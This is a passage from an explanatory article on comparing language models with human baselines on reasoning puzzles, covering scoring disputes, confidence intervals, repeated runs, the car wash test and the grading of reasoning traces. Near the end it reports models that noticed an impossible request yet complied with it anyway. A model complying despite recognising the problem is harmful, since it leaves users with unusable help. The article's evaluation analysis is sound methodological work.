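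How the models' longer answers are marked makes a bigger difference. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 people to judge all 840 of them, and overruled the original mark when at least 80 per cent of an answer's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 marks from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the share marked right by about 16 percentage points. For more than a third of the answers, the judges didn't reach 80 per cent agreement either way.

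One reason for the disagreement is that half of the items don't have a provable answer. For example, one item reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly" and asks whether Molly was kissed. The answer key gives "no", but Donna or someone else could have kissed her. Because the sentences only list things that happened, the "no" answers depend on assuming that the text mentions every kiss and hug. When a model replied to a similar question that it didn't have enough information, the original study marked it wrong.

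Kisses and hugs are also often mutual, which makes "yes" tempting. In both studies people made more errors on items about kissing, hugging and greeting, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. Dentella and colleagues recognize that some people may read "kiss" this way. They attribute people's errors to such differences in interpretation and to the limits of human processing, but treat the models' errors as evidence of missing understanding, so they apply the distinction between performance and competence only to people.

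Llama 2 shows why models and people should be given the same test. Its written answers were right 66 per cent of the time in the original study, but Rakshit and colleagues found that it gave the answer in the key a higher probability than the alternative on every item. Its probabilities therefore contained information that was often not reflected in its written answers. But comparing that perfect score with people's 85 per cent would instead be unfair to people, because nobody can measure their probabilities in the same way.

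### When conditions can't or shouldn't match

No tester can match every condition for models and people. People get tired and remember a puzzle after solving it, whereas a model can start each run afresh. Even with the same one-minute limit, a model can write far more than a person. Matching conditions can also defeat the purpose of a test. Psychologists who study how animals and people learn from rewards give rats water and adults money, because they would learn nothing about how rats learn by giving them dollars.

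The right way to match test conditions for models and people depends on the claim being tested. If someone wants to know whether to give a puzzle to a model or a colleague, each should work in its usual way, with thinking mode for the model and paper for the colleague. Equal limits would make this comparison less useful. The tester should report the time and cost as well as the answers.

A test can show that people or models can't solve a puzzle only if it gives them a good chance to solve it. People need clear wording, enough time and a reason to try. Models need the same care, including thinking mode and a prompt that explains the task. If the claim is about how well people follow speech as they hear it, however, the test should not allow rereading.

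A mismatch matters less when it favors the side that loses. Evelina Leivada, one of the researchers on the original comprehension study, says the aim was to give the models the best possible conditions to answer correctly. For instance, a correct first word counted even if the rest of the answer contradicted it. This leniency can't explain why the models lost. o1-mini and GPT-5 beat people who could reread the text, so taking it away from people would only have widened the gap.

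Other claims need different measurements. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from human-like performance, which also means making similar errors and being unsure about the same things. A model that always solved the married-person problem would be well above human level on it but not human-like, since most people choose "cannot be determined". Comparing a model with a person also reveals little about how well they would perform together. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want researchers to test teams of people and models much more often, while still testing models alone for the questions such tests can answer.

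### Which people to compare with

"Human performance" can mean a group's average score, its best member's score or the scores of experts. The group is often a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easy to recruit. Ivanova advises researchers to state which population they tested, since results from educated people in rich Western countries may not hold elsewhere.

Some comparisons don't test people and just assume that they would do well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social situations, morals and humor, and people agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. Many of those questions are matters of opinion, so disagreement doesn't mean that people were wrong. But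 people also make many errors on short deductions with provable answers, so we can't assume that a puzzle is easy for humans without testing them on it.

Comparing a model with the best person in a group creates a different problem, because the best score is partly luck. Dentella and colleagues note that 51 of their 400 participants made no errors, while ChatGPT-4 made some. But if everyone had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of their 20 questions right, and gave the same answer whenever a question was repeated, about 49 people would have perfect scores (400 × 0.9²⁰). People did sometimes change their answers, so luck probably explains fewer than 49 of the perfect scores. ChatGPT-4 also had to get 240 answers right for a perfect score, while each person had to get 60.

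The highest human score in *JustLogic* is 100 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.8 per cent. Four of the 18 human participants reached 100 per cent, each by answering seven out of seven questions correctly. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and earned $24 an hour.

For a score of seven out of seven, *JustLogic* reports a 95 per cent confidence interval from 64.6 to 100 per cent, so a person whose true success rate is well below GPT-5.5's could easily get a perfect score. With the paper's method, the lower end of the interval for n correct answers out of n is n ÷ (n + 3.84). A person would have to answer 73 questions without an error to raise that lower end to 95 per cent.

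The human average of 73 per cent is also uncertain, with an interval from 64.7 to 80.0. GPT-5.5 was scored on 1,050 questions, but people answered only 42 of them. On those 42, GPT-5.5's lead over people was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only DeepSeek R1 had a significant lead, although its overall score was lower, at 80.9 per cent.

Beating the average person on this benchmark may not take much deduction. When the correct answer is "uncertain", the statement being judged usually doesn't appear among the premises, and it often has simpler wording. A rule that uses only these clues scores 79.6 per cent, more than the human average.

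The early human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of everyday trick questions, was 92 per cent and came from a handful of motivated people. That may be a fair estimate of what people can do when they try hard, but it is a poor estimate of how a typical person would do. Giving the same few people more questions would make their own scores more precise, but finding out how much other people differ from them requires testing more people.

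Human baselines often use small convenience samples, give people and models different test items, and lack estimates of uncertainty, according to a 2025 review described in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

### Scales for the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues propose a scale based on the share of the world's population who could answer a question correctly, to replace comparisons between models and whichever people happened to take a test. If that share is p, the difficulty level is −log(p), with the logarithm in some base B. In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. If the 10 per cent success rate on Wason's selection task held worldwide, the task would be at level 1. A model could then have a level for each ability,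 and that level would mean the same thing whatever test the model took.

The abilities come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which describes levels of demand for each. For comprehension, level 0 needs no language, as when an animal uses a stick to reach a banana. Higher levels involve implied meanings, and then texts with several layers of meaning. A language model reads each question and assigns it a level for each ability.

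Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues also use language models to estimate the success rates. A model receives a question, the success rate of a group that has answered it and a description of that group. It then estimates how the whole world would do, accounting for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

The researchers could check this method only on a smaller scale, by asking models to predict everyone's results on a test from one subgroup's results. On a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to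 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. So on the more international test, the adjustment seems to have made the ranking of the questions worse.

The results also show that one step up the scale doesn't mean the same thing for every ability. The original scales were based on the assumption that each step would cut the share of people who succeed to about a tenth. By the new estimates, a step in attention cuts it to about a seventeenth, while a step in comprehension hardly changes it. The researchers suggest adjusting the scales to correct for this, but the corrections rest on the same estimates. The world's population also differs from the people who took these tests far more than those people differ from one another. Until someone tests a much broader sample, a score for a stated group on the same puzzles is better evidence than an estimate for all of humanity.

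## Repeating the question and comparing the counts

Even if a model and a person get the same puzzle under fair conditions, one answer from each is weak evidence of which is better at it. Suppose the model's success rate is m, the person's is h, and neither answer affects the other. The chance that only the model is right is m(1 − h), and the chance that only the person is right is h(1 − m). If both rates are 70 per cent, each chance is 21 per cent, as found earlier. If the model's rate is 90 per cent and the person's is 70, only the model is right in 27 per cent of pairs of answers and only the person in 7 per cent. In the other 66 per cent, both are right or both are wrong, so the pair gives no evidence of which is better.

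The person solves a puzzle like this and the stronger model misses it 7 per cent of the time. Someone who tries ten such puzzles therefore has about an even chance of seeing this happen at least once (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52), which is enough to mislead them.

### An argument about GPT-4

*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) describes 21 simple reasoning problems and reports that GPT-4, then the strongest model available, solved none of them. Arkoudas made up most of the problems and altered the rest to keep the model from relying on remembered answers. The paper analyzes GPT-4's explanations one by one instead of computing a score, and concludes that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning". People also make mistakes, but Arkoudas argued that a person who consistently made these ones under repeated questioning would clearly lack basic logical concepts.

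Readers of the technology forum Hacker News then tried the problems themselves. One of them, owenversteeg, typed five into the ChatGPT website and reported that GPT-4 got them all right. One of the five has the same structure as the married-person problem. In a stack of five blocks, the second from the top is green and the fourth is not. Is a green block directly on top of one that isn't green? The answer is yes, whatever the color of the third block. GPT-4 failed a sixth problem, a version of Wason's selection task, which about 90 per cent of people also get wrong.

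Chance is unlikely to explain all five reversals. If GPT-4 had the same success rate p on each problem, the probability of failing all five once and then solving all five once would be (p(1 − p))⁵, which is at most about 1 in 1,000, when p is 50 per cent. This probability would be higher if Arkoudas had picked the problems because GPT-4 failed them. The model may also have changed. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI kept updating the version behind the website, and owenversteeg couldn't find in the paper which version Arkoudas had used.

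Another reader, benlivengood, asked GPT-4 in ten new sessions whether the number of negation signs in front of the letter p was odd or even. There were 27 signs. GPT-4 counted 27 three times, 26 five times, and 25 and 24 once each. Its count was therefore odd in four runs but exactly right in only three of them. A tester should decide before seeing the answers whether to score the exact count or only whether it is odd or even.

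Neither count shows the consistent failure that Arkoudas's argument requires. But benlivengood went too far in suggesting that a 30 per cent success rate would also make owenversteeg's results unsurprising. At that rate, five correct answers out of five would occur about once in 400 tries. The better suggestion was that every study of this kind should report the answers to at least ten exact repeats of each question.

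### The car wash test

A test from early 2026 used ten repeats. In its question, someone wants to wash their car and asks, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The solver has to assume that the car is at home, so the answer isn't quite provable.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports the results of asking each model to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose "drive". In ten more runs each, 5 models were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. The wrong answers typically argued that 50 meters is a short walk. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) say they think the stated distance distracts the model from the need to bring the car.

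The models' average accuracy hardly changed when the question was repeated. They were right in 11 of 53 single runs (21 per cent) and in 106 of the 530 later runs (20 per cent). Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but the number of successful models fell from 11 to 5 because a model now had to be right ten times out of ten, not just once.

The first run predicted later results fairly well for groups of models, but poorly for some individual models. The 11 models that passed it were right in 75 per cent of their later runs, compared with 6 per cent for the other 42. But Perplexity's Sonar passed the first run and then failed all ten later runs, while GLM-4.7 failed the first and then passed six of ten. Treating one correct answer as a 100 per cent success rate would have overstated the 11 models' later performance by 25 percentage points.

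For a human baseline, the survey company Rapidata put the same question and two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". Wunderlich says people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The article's scores show that the number is 46, because seven models were right at least eight times out of ten. Wunderlich seems to have counted only the five models with perfect scores as ahead of people.

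### What ten runs can show

A model that is right in seven runs out of ten may have a true success rate well above or below 70 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs. It includes every rate p for which the observed share of right answers, x/n, is no more than 1.96 standard deviations from p:

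|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For seven right answers out of ten, the interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent. At a true rate of 40 per cent, ten runs would give four right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.55, so seven is just close enough to be plausible. A simpler method puts the observed share into the right-hand side instead of p. With ten out of ten, that gives a range of zero width, even though ten runs can't prove that a model never fails. Wilson's method gives 72 to 100 per cent for the same result.

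| Right answers in ten runs | Models | 95 per cent interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash Lite, 3 Flash and 3 Pro) | 72 to 100 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | 49 to 94 |
| 7 | GPT-5 | 40 to 89 |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 | 31 to 83 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 24 to 76 |
| 4 | three models | 17 to 69 |
| 2 | three models | 6 to 51 |
| 1 | four models | 2 to 40 |
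| 0 | 33 models | 0 to 28 |

The interval for the 10,000 people is much narrower, from 70.6 to 72.4 per cent. Forty-three models were therefore clearly below the human rate on this question. Five more, with scores from five to eight, could be above or below it. Wunderlich notes that GPT-5 and people were about equally reliable, but GPT-5 could be 30 points worse than people or nearly 20 points better. Even the perfect scores are only moderately strong evidence, because a model with the human rate would get ten out of ten about 3 per cent of the time. After a single correct run, the interval is 21 to 100 per cent, and a tester needs more than 300 runs to measure a rate near 70 per cent to within five points either way.

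These intervals allow only for chance variation under the same conditions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the question with the distance changed to 100 meters, using three sets of instructions. When the prompt contained only a short reasoning procedure, the model was right in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a follow-up. When the same procedure was part of a longer prompt written for a real product, the model was right in 6 of 20 runs with one version and 0 of 20 with another. The interval for 0 out of 20 ends at 16 per cent and the interval for 20 out of 20 starts at 84 per cent, so a tester who used only one of these prompts could have been very confident and badly wrong about the results with the others.

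For the same reason, the large number of people doesn't make the human rate accurate in every respect. Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think. If a fifth of them pressed a button at random, 77 per cent of the rest must have been right. The models had to give a reason as well as a choice, and those that wrote the reason first had a chance to take the missing car into account before choosing. Both differences probably favored the models, which makes the failure of the 43 weaker models more convincing but weakens the evidence for the lead of the five perfect ones.

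The test also came from a company that sells related products. Opper provides access to many models through one service, and its article recommends giving models better context, which Opper's products do. In the forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, the tester calls Opper "my startup" and says that a single run "doesn't prove much". However, Opper published every answer and reason, so others can check the counts.

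### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

GPT-5 was right in 70 per cent of its runs and 71.5 per cent of people were right, but the first figure describes how one system's answers vary and the second describes how a population divides when each person answers once. With one answer per person, we can't tell whether 71.5 per cent of people would choose "drive" every time and the rest never would, or whether everyone has a 71.5 per cent chance of choosing it on any given day. The truth is probably in between, since people in the study by Dentella and colleagues sometimes changed their answers when a question was repeated. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the answers, because asking again can expose an occasional slip but not a mistake that the same person makes every time.

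Answers from repeated runs of one model usually vary much less than answers from different people. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same experiments that psychologists had given people and compared the spread of answers to each question. At temperature 1, the variability among a model's runs was 72 per cent of that among people for GPT-5.2, 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 per cent for Gemma 4 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus. Most of these questions ask for judgments, such as how much someone is to blame, so the percentages may not carry over to logic puzzles.

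One of their examples shows how different the two kinds of spread can be. People saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Of the 11 people, 2 said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, each time because all the numbers are odd. The researchers picked this example because people and models disagreed strongly, so it isn't typical.

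*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) found even less variation in Llama 3.3 70B. The model and 108 people rated the ability of someone described in a sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 30 sentences with the word "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model gave a 5 in all 2,400 runs. Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling one model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people, because the runs vary around a single judgment while people differ in how they interpret the sentence.

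Raising the temperature to 2 on some of the sentences hardly changed the model's ratings. If there are only two possible answers and one has a probability of 99.9 per cent at temperature 1, its probability is still about 97 per cent at temperature 2. A tester therefore can't turn one model into a varied population by making its answers more random.

The reasons in Opper's data are just as uniform. Claude Opus 4.1 chose "walk" ten times and converted the distance to 164 feet in all ten of its reasons. Ten people who chose "walk" would be unlikely to all make that conversion.

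Models also aren't independent in the way that people are. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) asked a similar question through the ordinary chat websites. With thinking mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word. Counting them as four failures would be like counting one person four times. Wunderlich's list has nine models from Anthropic and twelve from OpenAI. It also includes both "Gemini 2.5 Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro EU", which are presumably the same model on different servers. The two scored four and two out of ten, a difference that chance easily explains. So the finding that 11 of 53 models passed describes that list, not language models in general.

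### Scores on many puzzles

The car wash test has only one item, so running it more times can't support a claim about puzzles in general, which requires many items.

To score a model on many puzzles, the tester averages the runs on each puzzle and then averages those averages across puzzles. The standard error shows how far the score would typically shift if the tester drew a new set of puzzles of the same kind. It is the standard deviation of the puzzle averages divided by the square root of the number of puzzles.

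A common mistake is to treat every run as a new puzzle. Suppose a model answers 50 puzzles ten times each and is always right on 35 and always wrong on 15. Its score is 70 per cent. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2 points, but the correct figure is 6.5, because the test has only 50 puzzles. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) calls this error pseudoreplication, a term from ecology, and describes a formula from survey research that shows its size. With k runs per puzzle, the formula divides the number of answers by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where ρ measures how alike the runs on one puzzle are, to get the equivalent number of independent answers. In the example ρ is 1, so the 500 answers are equivalent to 50 independent ones.

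The repeat test by Sharma and colleagues gives a rough estimate of ρ for a recent model. About 10 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts changed, compared with the 33 per cent expected if the answers were unrelated, so ρ is about 0.7 (1 − 0.10/0.33). With one run on each of the 215 puzzles, the standard error is 2.8 points. Ten runs per puzzle would lower it only to 2.4, while the same total number of runs spread over ten times as many puzzles would lower it to 0.9. Wu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised Gemma 4's runs per question from 5 to 50. Its measured agreement with people stayed almost the same, and so did the confidence interval, because the uncertainty came mainly from the choice of experiments.

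Repeating a question with small changes can be more useful than repeating it exactly. The car wash question always offered "walk" before "drive", and a tester could reverse the order in half of the runs. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. Its agreement with human judges was slightly higher when the researchers varied the order (62.5 per cent) than when they used exact repeats (60.9 per cent), for the same cost.

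Giving people and models the same puzzles also makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can compare their results on each puzzle. Here is an invented example with five puzzles and success rates in per cent.

| Puzzle | Model | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Average | 80 | 62 | 18 |

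If the model and the people had answered different sets of puzzles with these rates, the 18-point difference would have a standard error of about 16 points and could easily be due to chance. Because they answered the same puzzles, the tester can calculate the standard error from the last column, which gives only about 4 points. Puzzle 4 is hard for both the model and the people, and comparing them puzzle by puzzle removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

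The gain from pairing disappears when people and models find different puzzles hard. In the Riddle Riddle study, models did better on the genuine riddles and people did better on the altered ones, so the differences on individual items must vary widely around the small overall gap. A paired analysis would therefore have a large standard error.

People rarely answer every item. In the Riddle Riddle study each person answered six of the 60, so some may have had an easier selection than others. A mixed-effects logistic regression can correct for this. It estimates the probability p of a right answer from an equation such as

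log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × model + person + item

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The term "model" is 1 for a language model's answer and 0 for a person's, so b measures the gap between them. If b is 1, the model's odds are 2.7 times as high, so where people succeed 71.5 per cent of the time, the model would succeed about 87 per cent of the time. The last two terms account for differences in people's ability and items' difficulty. All of one model's runs share a single "person" term, so they don't count as many participants. The tester should also let the gap vary from item to item, since otherwise the analysis may overstate the certainty that the gap would hold for new puzzles. Brousse and Radpour used a version of this method for ratings, with separate terms for participants and sentences.

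Claims about language models in general need many models as well as many items. According to Didenko and colleagues, standard methods become reliable with about 50 independent groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time gives one 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

### Majority votes and best attempts

Testers sometimes combine several runs into one score. In a majority vote, the answer that comes up most often counts as the model's answer. In a best-of-k score, the model succeeds if at least one of its k runs is right. The table shows how both methods affect the score on a yes-or-no question when the runs are independent. All figures are percentages.

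| Success rate per run | Majority of 3 right | Majority of 11 right | At least 1 of 11 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 91 |
| 40 | 35 | 25 | 99.6 |
| 70 | 78 | 92 | 100 |

Voting helps when single runs are right more than half the time and hurts when they are right less often. In the discussion of Arkoudas's paper, a reader called tornato7 pointed out that a model that is right 51 per cent of the time would almost certainly be right by majority vote after 10,000 runs. This is correct for a single question with two possible answers, where the chance is about 98 per cent. But a model can also score 51 per cent by always solving 51 of 100 puzzles and never solving the other 49, and voting would not change that score. The high value of ρ for GPT-6.1 Sol suggests that, on many puzzles, recent models are closer to always succeeding or always failing.

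If a model's answer is decided by majority vote over repeated runs, the human answer should be decided by majority vote too. On the car wash question, a model with a 70 per cent success rate would be right 92 per cent of the time with a vote of 11 runs, about 20 points above the 71.5 per cent success rate of individual people. But a majority vote of 11 people drawn at random and asked separately would be right about 94 per cent of the time. On the married-person problem, most people wrongly choose "cannot be determined", so a vote would make the human result worse.

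Best-of-k scores inflate results much more. In the car wash test, 20 of the 53 models were right at least once in ten runs, 5 were right every time, and the average success rate was 20 per cent. A report could therefore use the same 530 answers to give a success rate of 38, 9 or 20 per cent. On a question with two options, tossing a coin ten times would almost always produce at least one right answer. A comparable test of people could give each person the same number of tries, or count a group of ten people as successful if any one of them was right. If the 10,000 people in the survey were divided into groups of ten, practically 100 per cent of the groups would succeed.

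A best-of-k score is meaningful if the solver can identify which of its attempts is right without seeing the answer key. This is possible in the apple puzzle because checking an order against the four clues takes only a few steps. A model that writes ten orders, checks each one and submits the one that fits has solved the puzzle, and so has a person who does the same on paper. If the tester picks the right order instead, the tester has done the checking for the solver.

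## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A correct answer can come from a sound deduction, a remembered solution or a lucky guess, and all three raise the success rate equally. A tester has to read the steps as well as the answer to tell them apart.

### How to grade a trace

The grader splits the trace into steps and notes what each one concludes and which clues or earlier steps it relies on. The grader then looks for a counterexample to each step. If a step only restates a clue, the grader compares it with the wording of the puzzle, in case the solver misread the clue.

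When checking a step in a solver's reasoning, the grader should use only the premises that the step relies on. If a puzzle has a single solution, every true statement about that solution follows from all the clues together, so a grader that used all the clues would pass even a guess that happened to be true. Suppose a solver of the apple puzzle writes, "C finished ahead of A, so E finished last." E did finish last, but the clue about C and A allows E to finish anywhere, so the step is invalid.

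A program can check the reasoning if the steps are easy to translate into logic. Richardson and colleagues used one to grade the conclusions of 38 language models. The program accepted a conclusion only if it found no counterexample.

Grading the steps and the answer separately gives four combinations.

| | All steps valid | At least one invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The solver deduced the answer, or justified one it already had | The solver guessed, remembered the answer or made errors that did no harm |
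| Wrong answer | The solver misread a clue, or gave an answer that doesn't match the steps | An error in the steps probably led to the wrong answer |

Valid steps can't lead from true clues to a false conclusion, so a wrong answer with valid steps suggests that the solver misread a clue, for example by attaching "behind B" to the wrong person, or gave an answer that doesn't match the steps. The same table works for people who write out their reasoning.

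### The nine-horse puzzle

London (2024), in *This is the BEST prompt to tell if your LLM can TRULY*, gave several chatbots a puzzle about a horse race. Kate, Britney and Harry each train three horses. The winning horse earns its trainer 9 points, the next 8, and so on down to 1 for the last. One of Harry's horses, Bored Bronco, comes last. The judges need a photograph to place two of Kate's horses, and her third finishes further back. All three trainers tie on points. The chatbots had to work out where each horse finished.

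The points add up to 45, so each trainer has 15. A horse in position p earns 10 − p points, so each trainer's three positions also add up to 15 (30 − 15). The trainer of the last horse needs two other positions that add up to 6, either 1 and 5 or 2 and 4.

- With 1-5-9, the trainer of the second-placed horse needs 13 more. Only 6 and 7 give that, which leaves 3-4-8.
- With 2-4-9, the trainer of the winner needs 14 more. Only 6 and 8 give that, which leaves 3-5-7.

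If the photograph was needed to separate Kate's two horses from each other, they finished in neighboring positions. No trainer has neighboring positions in the second grouping. In the first, 2-6-7 contains a neighboring pair, but the remaining horse finished ahead of them, not behind. Kate's horses therefore finished 3-4-8. One of Harry's horses finished last, so his were 1-5-9, which leaves 2-6-7 for Britney's.

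The chatbots London first tried all failed. A few days later, in March 2024, London published a correct answer from Claude 3 Opus, with its full working. The model is now outdated, but its solution is still good for grading practice.

| Step | What the model concluded | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The points add up to 45. | valid |
| 2 | Each trainer scored 15. | valid |
| 3 | Kate's positions are x, x + 1 and y, and 2x + y = 14. | valid, but with a wrong explanation |
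| 4 | Harry's other horses earned 14 points, which must be 5 + 9. | invalid, because 8 + 6 is also 14 |
| 5 | By elimination, Britney's horses finished 3-4-8. | invalid, because Kate's horses had no positions yet |
| 6 | x = 1 and x = 2 fail and x = 3 works, so Kate's horses finished 3-4-8. | invalid, because x = 4 gives 4-5-6 |
| Summary | Kate 3-4-8, Britney 2-6-7, Harry 1-5-9 | right, but contradicts step 5 |

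In step 3, the model added Kate's positions as if they were points. The equation is still true, because her positions and her points both happen to add up to 15. If Kate had scored 16 points, her positions would have added up to 14 and the same method would have given a false equation. A grader who records only "valid" or "invalid" would miss this error, so a note is useful.

London called the arithmetic "slightly spotty" but thought the model had reasoned through the problem. The more serious fault is that in steps 4 and 6 the model each time chose one possibility without ruling out another. Other clues rule out both alternatives, so these errors didn't affect the answer. The model probably wasn't guessing blindly, since there are 1,680 ways to divide nine positions among three trainers. But the written steps don't establish the answer, so the solution belongs in the table's top right cell.

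In June 2024, London gave the same model the same prompt at temperature 0, and it got the puzzle wrong. London suspected that Anthropic had made an unannounced change. Rounding differences on the server can also change an answer at temperature 0, so the failure doesn't prove that the model had changed.

### A prominent cue and an unstated requirement

Most of the models that Opper tested on the car wash question answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *The Model Says Walk*. They varied the distance and compared the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word, without letting the models write any reasoning first.

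At 100 meters, six of the seven models preferred "walk" in all six phrasings of the question. Their average preference for walking ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

The models' preference for walking weakened gradually as the distance grew, along a curve shaped much like the one for coffee. Needing the car moved the whole curve towards "drive" but didn't flatten it, and the six models switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. If the need for the car had determined their answer, they would have preferred "drive" at every distance.

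The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive" in all six phrasings, but its preference also depended on distance. The researchers measured preference as the logarithm of the odds in favor of walking, and the model scored only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 meters away. The need for the car lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average, which was enough to keep them below zero, in favor of driving, at every distance. The model was right partly because it favored walking only weakly even when the errand didn't require the car.

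A tester can detect right answers of this kind by removing the requirement and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. Li and colleagues gave ten models 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model or group | Followed the requirement when it applied | Followed it when it didn't apply | Average accuracy on both versions |
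|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 70.5 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 93.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the questions with the requirement but came fourth when both versions counted. The human scores are somewhat too high because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

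The models still had trouble with questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

A model that grades answers can make a related mistake. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 about the hidden requirement and asked it to grade answers to both versions, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the version where the requirement didn't apply. It made no errors when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

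### Prompts that help models notice the requirement

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question with a distance of 100 meters. Without special instructions, the model was wrong in all 20 runs. When instructed to state the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right in 17 of 20. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in those 17 runs, and as getting the person there in the other three.

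Given more facts, including that the car was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly only 6 times in 20. Writing down the goal before choosing seems to have helped more. A written goal that mentions the car makes "drive" a more likely continuation.

However, Jo tested only a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model favor driving everywhere would have looked just as good. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on their paired questions, including one that asked for the steps or resources the goal required. Across four models, only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt produced a statistically reliable gain, of about four points. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable. With this prompt, the rate at which DeepSeek R1 applied requirements where there were none rose by 31 points,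 while its accuracy on the ordinary questions hardly changed. Li and colleagues used different prompts and models from Jo's, so Jo's result may still hold on paired questions, but it needs to be tested on them.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu and colleagues attributed the error to the stated distance. They also tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests include numbers that invite a calculation, and more of these numbers made the models less likely to object. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases. Because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, the scores don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

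Some models noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. The paper reports that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2 per cent of the time after recognizing a trap, but that figure leaves out cases in which it recognized the trap and properly refused. Across all cases, it noticed the trap but complied in 44.0 per cent and avoided the trap in 27.1 per cent. On those figures, it went along with about 62 per cent of the traps it noticed.

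The researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact by itself. More than 90 per cent of the answers were right, so the models usually had the knowledge. Prompts that told two models to check whether a task was feasible also raised their scores considerably. But every request in the test was impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the same prompts would make a model object to reasonable requests.

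### Belief bias in models

Models, like people, can judge a syllogism about familiar things by its conclusion rather than its logic. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) asked 14 models to label each of 160 syllogisms "correct" or "incorrect". They started with 40 syllogisms and made three altered versions of each: one with invented words in place of the subject matter, one with the premises reversed, and one with both changes.

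They measured belief bias as the difference in accuracy between items where logic and belief agree and items where they conflict. Logic and belief agree when an argument is valid and its conclusion believable, or when it is invalid and its conclusion unbelievable. The fourth column of the table gives the published gap in percentage points, and the last column gives an estimate of the gap there would be if believability had no effect.

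| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 43 |
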